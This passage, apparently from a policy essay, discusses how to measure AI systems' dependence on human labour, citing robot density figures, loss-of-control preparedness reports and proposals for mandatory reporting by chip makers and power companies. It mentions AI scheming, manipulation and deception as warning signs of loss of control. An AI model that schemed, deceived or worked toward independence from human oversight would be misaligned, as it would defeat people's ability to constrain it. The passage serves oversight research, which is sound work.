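The closest regularly published statistic is robot density. Forrester's *What If Half Your Employees Were Robots?* defines this as the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, and gives 429 for Germany and 1,012 for South Korea. Robot density is useful for comparing countries but is a poor measure of dependence. If a factory dismissed half its staff and kept its robots, its density would double, even if it couldn't run for an hour without the remaining workers.

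People who monitor AI for loss of control mostly track things other than self-sufficiency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These signs are worth watching, but an AI population could become self-sufficient without showing any of them if companies automated the AI supply chain for profit.

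Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the United States might track how far companies have combined robots with advanced AI. Tracking this would come closer to what Cotra wants, but it wouldn't by itself show how many people AI needs. Chip makers and power companies probably know how often their machines need human help and how long each site can run without it. They have commercial reasons to keep those figures private, so a government would probably have to require companies to report them, perhaps in confidence.
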